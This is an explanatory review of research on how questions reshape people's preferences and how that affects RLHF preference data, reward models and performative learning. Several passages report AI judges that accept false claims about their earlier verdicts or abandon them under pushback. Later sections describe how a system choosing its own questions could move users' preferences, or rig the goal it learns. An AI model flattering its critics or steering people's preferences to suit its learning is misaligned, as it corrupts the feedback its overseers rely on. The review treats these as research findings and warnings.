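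As with the Swedish voters, some participants may simply have wanted to appear consistent, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that defending an answer aloud may have worked as a public commitment. The final ratings in the face experiment are some evidence against this, because participants rated all 30 faces one at a time in random order and would have had trouble keeping track of which ones they were supposed to like. But we can't tell from the political experiments whether participants really changed their opinions or wanted to stand by what they had said a week earlier.

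### Choices that nobody swaps

If self-perception theory is right, an AI system could change what people want just by asking them to choose, because people can infer their preferences from their own choices. This could happen even if the system doesn't swap their answers, and most don't. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and infers that she must like it, having forgotten that she was in a hurry or that it was on special offer.

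Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tried to isolate the effect of choosing with what they called blind choice. They asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to vacation in each of 80 places. They then told participants that pairs of these places would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed strings of symbols. Two place names appeared only after the button press, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked.

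Participants then rated the starred places higher than before, but their ratings of the rejected places didn't change. When a computer openly made the choice for two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, neither set of ratings changed. Apparently, a choice affects people's ratings only if they believe they made it, which fits self-perception theory. The statistical evidence is weak, though. Izuma and Murayama point out that the difference between blind choice and a computer's choice is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. A follow-up reported effects up to three years later, but they note that the difference from the control condition wasn't significant at three years.

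Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a much larger test with real money and no deception. They first offered people in Britain a choice between a target bet and one that was obviously better or worse. For example, the target might offer a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, while the alternative paid 20 pence less for the top prize. Nearly everyone took the better bet, so the researchers could randomly assign people to choose or reject the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new bet that was not clearly better or worse.

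The analysis covered 586 people who had always taken the obviously better bet. In eight later choices, those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so choosing a bet for an obvious reason evidently does little to make people like it.

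This result is compatible with self-perception theory. A participant who took £4.70 over £4.50 knew why, and she could infer nothing from that reason about how she felt about the next bet. The shampoo buyer has forgotten her reason and has to guess what it was. So choosing is more likely to affect people's later preferences when they can't say why they chose, which often happens when two options are almost equally good.

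### Questions about what people will do

Questions can also influence behavior without offering a choice. In 1993, the marketing researchers Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported that asking households whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer made them more likely to buy one. Psychologists now use the term "question-behavior effect" for a change in what people do caused by asking them about it.

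*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 published tests and found that asking such questions changed later behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. It found little support for any of the usual explanations, including dissonance and the idea that a question makes existing attitudes come to mind more easily.

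Later, more careful studies have found smaller effects or none. One analysis of 94 tests found an effect size of 0.14, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. Another combined 43 health studies with more than 100,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.06, along with signs that null results had gone unpublished. Two large preregistered trials found no effect on bowel cancer screening or organ donation.

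Suppose half of a group would go for a health check without prompting. By the usual conversion, an effect of 0.24 would raise that to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 to about 53%. The lower figure is more believable for health behavior, and even that may be too high if some null results are missing.

People can also change their behavior without changing what they want. Someone who makes an appointment after a survey about health checks may have wanted one all along and just needed a reminder. A system that learns from what people do can't easily distinguish this from a new preference, because in both cases the person starts to act only after being asked.

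### Giving reasons for an honest answer

Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had questioned whether people know the causes of their own behavior. Wilson also studied what happens when people try to explain their preferences. In 1991, he and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who analyzed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who just tasted the jams. Two years later, Wilson and other colleagues found that students who gave reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it weeks later than students who chose without giving reasons.

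Wilson proposed that people give reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they like something, and then adjust their opinion to fit. For example, it is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to describe its taste. The poster result is more persuasive than the jam result because students can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, but they can't be wrong about whether they regret choosing a poster. Both were small laboratory experiments, so they are better evidence of whether analyzing reasons can distort a preference than of how often it does.

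Each participant in the Lund political experiments also saw two answers that the tablet hadn't altered. People who explained these answers didn't become more or less extreme on average than people who only acknowledged them. In both experiments, the difference a few minutes later was close to 0 mm, with a margin of error of about 4 mm.

That average could hide movements in opposite directions. In their earlier analysis of the first experiment, Sivén and colleagues measured how far each rating had moved in either direction. A few minutes after participants had seen their genuine answers, their new ratings differed from the originals by about 6 mm if they had only acknowledged the answers and about 9 mm if they had explained them. A week later, the difference was about 10 mm in both groups. Explaining a genuine answer seems to have made ratings slightly less stable for a short time, without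 pushing them in any particular direction.

Wilson's students gave reasons before they chose a rating or a poster, whereas the Lund participants had already recorded an opinion. That may be why explaining had so little effect in Lund, although the experiments also differed in subject matter and how they measured the change.

### Which effects apply to a truthful AI

| What people did | What researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations |
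|---|---|---|
| Explained a face they believed they had chosen (Johansson and colleagues) | Later ratings | about 0.37 |
| Made a choice, 43 corrected studies (Enisman and colleagues) | Preferences | 0.40 |
| Made a choice, four corrected studies (Izuma and Murayama) | Preferences | 0.26 |
| Chose a bet for an obvious reason (Alós-Ferrer and Granic) | Later choices | None detected |
| Answered a question about their intentions (Wood and colleagues) | Behavior | 0.24 |
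| Answered questions about health, later analysis | Behavior | 0.06 |

Johansson and colleagues report an effect of 0.73 for the faces and argue that it is much stronger than that in other corrected studies. But they compared people who believed they had chosen the left face with people who believed they had chosen the right one, so 0.73 counts the effect twice, once in each direction. Halving it gives about 0.37. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but believing in a false choice doesn't seem to influence people much more than making a real one.

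The effects of false playback also apply to an honest system whenever its record is wrong. People's opinions change because they believe an answer is theirs, and a misclick or a bad summary can create that belief as easily as a card trick can. Someone who slightly prefers one reply, clicks on the other by mistake, and then sees it marked as her choice is in much the same position as a participant in a swapped trial. Johansson and colleagues suspect that such accidents happen in everyday life, though nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed.

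Choosing can change later preferences even when the choice is recorded correctly. The effect is modest and probably matters most when two options are nearly equal, because a small change can then decide which one a person prefers next time. Asking about intentions has a smaller effect on each person, but a widely used assistant asks many people. With an effect size of 0.06, asking a million users, half of whom would have acted anyway, would lead about 27,000 more to act.

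Asking people to explain an answer seems fairly harmless when the system has recorded that answer correctly. When the record is wrong, the question may help some people notice the mistake, but those who don't notice will have argued for an answer they never gave.

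## Constructed answers in the feedback that trains language models

A misclick or a software bug can record the wrong reply as the one an annotator preferred. Wu tested whether people would notice such an error during the kind of work that trains language models. Wu recruited fifty people through the online platform Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a dataset published by Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply the person had rejected.

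The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, compared with 13% in the original card trick. Eleven of the 50 annotators made all 18 objections. Nine of the other 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 people showed some awareness of it. Wu gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, but this treats the 200 trials as independent. Each person did four trials, so the real margin is wider.

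### Reasons that still fit the first choice

Wu also compared each written reason with the two replies:

| What the reason matched | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the annotator objected | 9% | Said it was not the answer they had selected |
| The reply they had chosen | 34.5% | Praised details about Columbus that only this reply contained |
| The reply on the page | 21% | Praised a list of steps that only this reply contained |
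| Neither reply in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The annotator who praised the mistaken account of Lucifer belongs to the 21%, the most striking group but not the largest. Of the 111 reasons that matched only one of the two replies, 69 matched the reply the annotator had really chosen. These annotators apparently chose for a reason they could still give, and may have typed it without rereading the page, which appeared less than a second after they clicked. Others may have noticed the swap and assumed it was a glitch.

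Language models did the coding, and Wu checked it by hand. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, since a second round of coding reclassified 13 reasons. The coders counted an objection only if the annotator said outright that this wasn't the reply they had chosen, so someone who only complained about the reply on the page counted as having missed the swap.

### Whether the first click was wrong

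Wu concludes that the signal used in training depends on how developers ask for it. The human study is weak evidence for this because the swap came after the choice. On an ordinary platform, the software saves the annotator's click, and what the annotator fails to notice later doesn't change it. The 91% figure shows how rarely annotators correct a false record, not how often their first click was wrong.

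According to Wu, it makes no difference to training whether annotators who said nothing had noticed the swap, because the label is corrupt either way. That is true only if the software has already saved the wrong answer, which does happen. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated replies. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Asking annotators to review their records probably wouldn't reliably catch such a bug, though it might work better than in Wu's study, because Wu's page hid the other reply and professional platforms often keep both on the screen.

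Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But the existing labels came from other people, so the low agreement could also reflect stable differences in which replies people prefer.

A better test is to ask the same person again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who came back after three days and judged pairs of replies they had seen before, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had called one reply only slightly better, they favored it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%.

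Someone who picks their favorite 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. So the overall figure is about what one would expect from people who have real preferences and report them imperfectly. With only 29 comparisons, the 59% could be the result of guessing. The researchers used only the clearer preferences to test models. This small experiment is better evidence about the first click than all 200 of Wu's swaps, and it suggests that the clicks to worry about are those between replies that people find about equally good.

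### AI judges told that they chose the other reply

Developers who distrust human annotators can ask a language model to pick the better reply. Wu had 15 models from eight companies, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, judge 200 pairs and explain each choice. Wu then praised each model for choosing the reply it had actually rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

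The models could still see their earlier choice and their reasons for it, so they could catch the false claim just by checking them. Wu therefore repeated the test with the reasons removed from the first answer. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six of the 15 models still caught nearly every false claim, and one did better without its reasons, although Wu's abstract presents the jump as a general finding. Evidently, only some of the models rely on comparing the claim with their earlier reasons.

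A third version produced a much larger effect. Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The models that had resisted a false record of their choice mostly gave in to this disagreement. Among the 13 models for which this test ran properly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

Wu adds that models were more likely to accept a false claim when their preference was weak. But Wu called a preference weak if the model had picked the reply that the human label rejected, which shows that the model disagreed with people rather than that it was unsure.

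These tests have the same limitation as the human study, because developers normally record an AI judge's first verdict without arguing with it. The tests matter more when a judge sees its earlier verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tended to stick to an answer presented as its own. This tendency disappeared when they attributed the same answer to another model, with the model changing its mind in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it couldn't.

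The design of the task also affects a judge's first verdict. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) varied how the task was structured, how many items a model labeled at once, whether it had to state its confidence, and which model did the labeling. It calls the resulting variation "instrument uncertainty". So replacing people with models doesn't remove the effect of how a question is asked, but it makes asking in several ways and comparing the results much cheaper.

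### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a third study, Wu deliberately corrupted training labels. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons after flipping up to half of the labels at random. Wu then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Accuracy is the share of these in which the model gives the chosen reply the higher score, and the margin is the average gap between the two scores. These are the results for the smaller model:

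| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs it ranked differently from the model with unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The margin halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu describes this as losing half of the reward signal and warns that developers who check only accuracy wouldn't notice it.

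The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that random label flips will shrink the margin, so a smaller margin is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose annotators prefer one reply 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 3. If 15% of the labels flip at random, that reply wins about 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.5. For slight preferences, nearly 25% of the labels must flip to halve the gap. A model that learned perfectly from such labels would lose half its margin and still rank the replies correctly. The smaller scores weaken the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but developers can adjust that penalty.

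The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels flipped, the model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels would also rank some pairs differently, so the flipped labels didn't cause all of these reversals.

Wu then tested whether damaged reward models choose worse replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and the undamaged reward model scored the reply that each reward model ranked highest. The benefit of choosing replies this way shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and it vanished at 50%, because flipping half the labels at random makes them all random. The damaged models' own scores for their chosen replies still rose when there were more replies to choose from. This would happen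 even with random scores, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, but it is still a good reason not to treat a rising reward as proof of better replies.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar robustness with a different method. With 25% random label noise, its reward models scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 84.3% without noise. At 100% noise, when every label was random, they scored 53%, close to chance. About half of random labels are right by luck, so 25% noise here is probably closer to flipping one label in eight in Wu's method.

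People are most likely to waver over close calls, though, so random flips may be the wrong test. Wu flipped 30% of the labels again, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs made the smaller model reverse its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with only 23% for the largest-margin pairs. The 40% was almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

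This is surprising because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a wrong label on a clear pair should push the scores harder than a wrong label on a close one. Wu explains the result by saying that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. That makes sense for correct labels, because the model can already predict the clear ones, but it doesn't explain why wrong labels on clear pairs did so little damage. Both models showed the same pattern, so it may be real, but it needs repeating on other data. If it holds up, it is bad news for developers, because disagreement in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

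### The same annotator on two occasions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in data that other researchers had already collected. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types:

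| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | An offer to move on from a discussion of slavery | 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63 and 85 |

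A measurement artifact is a score that reflects a problem with the task, such as an annotator not reading the reply. The researchers couldn't observe what annotators were thinking, so they inferred each score's type mainly from the content. They asked whether the reply was clearly good or bad, whether reasonable criteria for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

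All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their types capture something real, but the argument is nearly circular. A case becomes a non-attitude if a researcher can't imagine a preference about it, so greetings are bound to end up in that group. The person who rated the geocaching answer 89 and then 15 may have slipped with the mouse, or wanted a shorter answer the second time.

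Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also point out that they examined only inconsistent scores, so their 57% isn't an estimate of how many annotations are non-attitudes. Their broader figure for PRISM, that scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs, is hard to interpret because only 65 of those 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The replies in the other pairs differed at least slightly, which could justify different scores.

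A few careless annotators are unlikely to account for all the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention may still explain particular cases, because a normally careful person may well stop caring by the third greeting. Whether it does hardly matters for a greeting, since the score is uninformative either way, but it matters more for the reply about slavery, where a more attentive annotator might still have been torn.

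### Why averaging doesn't remove the effect of wording

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

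| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Nobody in this dataset rated identical wording twice, so some of these gaps would probably have appeared even with the same wording. The averages help separate the effect of wording from this inconsistency. About as many people gave very different ratings to the app prompts as to the reactor prompts. Increases and decreases nearly canceled out for the app, leaving an average difference of one point, while more of the reactor ratings moved in the same direction, leaving an average difference of 15 points.

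Each rating can be thought of as a sum:

rating = the person's view + an effect of the wording that people share + the person's own error

If individual errors are typically 30 points in either direction, the average of 100 ratings will typically be off by 30/√100, or 3 points. With 10,000 ratings it will be off by 0.3. But a wording that raises everyone's rating by 15 points raises the average by 15 points, however many people take part. If everyone sees the same wording, no one can detect the shift from the ratings, which may even agree closely with each other.

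One could object that the two reactor prompts aren't equivalent. The first is about "ignoring alarms" and the second is about maximizing power output, which sounds less reckless even though it also involves suppressing the automatic shutdown. If people noticed that difference and thought it mattered, the 15 points reflect a judgment rather than an error. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

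Survey researchers studied this effect long before chatbots existed. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites decades of their work, including the finding that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. It also reports that people labeling tweets for hate speech and offensive language called 40.0% of the tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% in a version with a different question order.

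### Better models of error

A natural response is to model the errors better. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model an answer in two stages, in which a person first forms an intention and outside factors may then flip the answer. The chance of a flip depends on the item, so the method can treat a hard comparison as less reliable than an easy one.

Such corrections can make results worse if they assume the wrong kind of error. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels so that shorter replies tended to win, as they might with hurried raters. Once the flips reached 20%, a method designed to handle noise did worse than the standard method, which makes no correction. The paper's own method, which doesn't model the noise explicitly, got worse only gradually. So a method can limit the damage from some systematic errors without knowing their form in advance.

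In all of these experiments, researchers take labels they treat as correct and corrupt them. The experiments can test whether a method recovers the original labels, but they can't show what it should recover if the annotator had no view before the question. For the reactor prompts, a developer with both versions could estimate the 15-point difference and subtract it, but would still have to decide whether the right rating was 80, 65 or something in between. If everyone had seen only the first version, no model could estimate the difference.

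### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers could instead remove the annotators who contradict themselves most. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results as well as adding noise. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and inconsistency correlated strongly and negatively with harm ratings (−0.65).

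The 18.6% figure appears to add together the results of two comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, these are 28 changes among 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half alone changed about 11% of the verdicts. Some prompts near the cutoff would probably change after removing a random half as well.

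A bigger problem is that the researchers' measure of inconsistency can penalize people for noticing real differences between prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about drugs 100, while another gives 100 to a request for a recipe and 20 to a question about health risks. The first counts as perfectly consistent and the second as inconsistent, although the second may have read the prompts more carefully.

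This could also produce the link with leniency. People who rate everything in a serious theme near the top of the scale will look both strict and consistent, because the scale leaves their ratings no room to vary. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but not that the stricter verdict is closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

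Screening people in advance wouldn't work either, because age, education, politics and the other traits in the data barely predicted who would be inconsistent. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency depends on the combination of person and topic.

### Wording the question to suit the algorithm

Some researchers want to make deliberate use of the way a question affects its answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that a learning algorithm assumes people judge by a certain standard. If people use a different one, the algorithm will learn the wrong thing from their answers. The researchers tried to change how people answer instead of changing the algorithm.

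Their participants compared short drives through a simple game world. A car lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One way to judge a drive is to add up the points within the drive shown. Another is to measure how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing by the first standard, but buying the ticket is a mistake by the second, whether or not it wins.

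They tried three ways of moving people toward one standard or the other:

- In the first experiment, the screen displayed the relevant number for each drive, without telling people to use it. Both groups moved significantly toward the standard they had seen (39 and 43 people, with 42 in a control group).
- In the second, people learned to calculate the number and practiced using it. Both groups of ten again moved significantly. When other groups had to apply the lesson to a new game, it carried over for total points but not for the quality of decisions, which was more tiring to work out.
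- In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small.

A variation of the third experiment shows how hard it is to predict how a question's wording will affect people's answers. The researchers added tunnels that took the car to a random place, and asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider both the points earned and where the car ended up. The question didn't significantly shift answers in that direction, but it did significantly shift them toward judging the quality of the decisions.

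Answers that fit the algorithm's assumption usually led it to learn a reward function that made the car drive better. But training people to add up points led to comparatively poor driving, even though it made them follow that standard more closely.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they are changing how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is true by design in their experiments, because they had taught every participant what each coin and move was worth. An annotator comparing two replies to someone in mourning hasn't been taught what each reply is worth. Asking her which is kinder might bring out a value she already has or make her care about kindness more than she otherwise would, and her answer would be the same either way. The experiments also involved sequences of decisions, and the researchers note that the two standards largely coincide for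 the single replies that most language-model feedback concerns.

Still, the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral, because people choose their own standards for answering it, while the algorithm interprets every answer by a single standard. A developer who asks separately about immediate outcomes and the quality of decisions at least knows what each answer is about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, because each contains information that the other lacks.

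### What annotators believe about the learner

Annotators' answers can also depend on what they expect of the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Even if two people care equally about speed and safety, one who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland road.

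They tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would favor caution more about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

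Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to make the groups equal. They counted only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. If the videos affected who passed the checks or felt confident, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. The study supports the claim that beliefs about the car can influence preferences, but it is poor evidence of how much they do.

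The preference for caution is sensible if the car drives badly, and becomes a problem only if that belief is wrong. Dandekar and colleagues show this in a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, where simulated annotators assumed that the learner would make random moves at a certain rate. When the learner never moved at random, it averaged 7.9 points if the annotators knew this and 3.5 if they thought half its moves would be random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.4 with annotators who knew this and −8.5 with annotators who expected none. But when 10% of its moves were random, it did better with annotators who expected none than with annotators who knew the true rate.

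They also prove that, in a simplified setting, if annotators misjudge the long-run value of an action by at most δ, the learner loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best it could have achieved. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, misjudging an action by 5 points could make the learner lose up to 50. The proof assumes that annotators otherwise make no errors and that the learner follows every preference exactly.

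Like the effect of wording, a false belief doesn't average out if annotators share it. If they have all seen the same demonstration or read the same news about a crash, hiring more of them won't correct the error. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behavior from time to time. This could make their beliefs more accurate, but whoever chooses what to show them would also influence their answers.

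### Checking the data

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeating items reveals unstable answers, but it can't show how a question's wording affects answers if the wording never changes. To measure that, a developer has to assign different wordings at random.

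People outside the company usually can't run either check. According to Lambert's online book on RLHF, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a kind of survey, examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and found that the company had disclosed too little to judge whose views its systems reflect. Pollsters are expected to publish their questions along with the percentages. Without the instructions given to annotators, someone who finds that a reward model scores cautious replies higher can't tell whether the annotators valued caution or were told to look for it.

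## Learning systems whose questions change what they measure

Suppose 100 people have weak preferences between two options, with 50 leaning toward A and 50 toward B. An assistant asks them which they prefer, but its question happens to be leading and moves 30 people from B to A, who keep their new preference afterwards. The assistant records that 80% prefer A. It asks everyone again a week later to check, and finds 80% again.

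The record is accurate, since 80 people now prefer A. But 30 of them preferred B until the assistant asked. If all 80 had preferred A all along, the assistant would have collected the same data. Asking more times wouldn't reveal the change, because it happened before anyone gave a first answer.

Randomly assigning people to different wordings can distinguish the two cases. If the assistant asks 50 people the leading question and another 50 a plainer one, it should find that about 80% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A. The 30-point gap measures the effect of the leading wording. With groups this small, the gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 30-point effect is easy to detect, but reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take well over a thousand people per group.

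The gap is only a difference between answers to two wordings, so it can't show that the plainer wording is neutral. It also doesn't show whether the leading question changed what people want or only what they said. To find out, the assistant would have to ask both groups the plain question later. If the gap is still there, the leading question probably changed what people want.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what repeated answers can establish. In its model, each person has a stable type, and a person's two answers are independent of each other given that type. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the covariance between people's first and second answers then measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. In the example, 80% choose A, so the average answer is 0.6. Everyone repeats their first answer, so the covariance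 is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, the highest value possible with that split.

By this measure, all the disagreement is lasting. Under Saravanan and colleagues' decision rule, the system would then personalize, giving each person what they chose, unless many people would rather not choose at all. For 30 people, that means acting on a preference the question created. The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes that asking people a question doesn't change their types.

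### Growing confident in a preference the learner produced

The same thing can happen with one person over many questions. The learner assumes she has a fixed probability of choosing A and estimates it from her answers. In fact, each leading question moves her probability, p, a tenth of the remaining way toward certainty:

new p = p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

If she starts at 50%, she reaches 94% after 20 questions. She answers A about 16 times, so the learner estimates 80%, with a standard error of 9 points. This matches neither her initial preference nor her current one. After 200 questions the estimate is 98%, with a standard error of 1 point. This is close to her current preference, but the learner has no indication that she began with no preference.

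It could look for a trend, since she chooses A about 63% of the time in her first five answers and 92% in her sixteenth to twentieth. But a friend's recommendation could produce the same trend. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine in one model the changes that a deployed system causes and those that would have happened anyway, and study when repeated retraining can keep up with both. Finding out why her preferences changed is harder than keeping up with them, and again requires comparing her with people who weren't asked the same questions.

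Their work belongs to a field called performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later have to predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes two standards for such models. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error on the data it brings about.

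The estimate of 80% is stable as long as the assistant keeps using the leading question. If the question had leaned equally far the other way, 20% would have been just as stable. Optimality is a worse standard than stability because, judged by prediction error alone, it favors the leading question. An assistant that predicts A for everyone is wrong about 50 people after the plain question but only 20 after the leading one. Researchers have already moved people's answers toward an algorithm's assumptions on purpose, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their driving game. A system that chose its own questions to minimize its prediction error could learn to move people's answers without anyone intending it.

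*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies these ideas to repeated rounds of RLHF, where each reward model shapes the replies that the next one learns from. Retraining settles quickly on a single stable reward model under certain conditions, including that the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, but the paper notes that this isn't guaranteed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences, as well as the model's outputs, change in response to what earlier versions of the model produced.

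Many methods still leave out this second kind of change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even a personalized assistant treats its current estimate of the user's preferences as its target. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the first round. A user in this model can tire of A, but not because of anything the assistant does, so the paper's guarantees don't cover the 30 people who switched.

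### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn a goal while trying to achieve it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so it earns 10 points if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is the goal. The child wants the highest possible score on whichever goal it ends up with.

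How much power this gives the child depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, but the child doesn't know which | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal probability, independently of each other | Decides the goal if they disagree, but the child can't predict how | Influenceable but not riggable |
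| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Lets the child pick its goal | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. It is riggable if the agent can change the goal it should expect to learn. That expected goal is the average of all the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, so the process is unriggable if the average is the same whatever the agent does. An assistant that can choose between the leading and the plain question is like the child in the last row, because its choice determines whether it can expect to learn that 80% prefer A or that 50% do.

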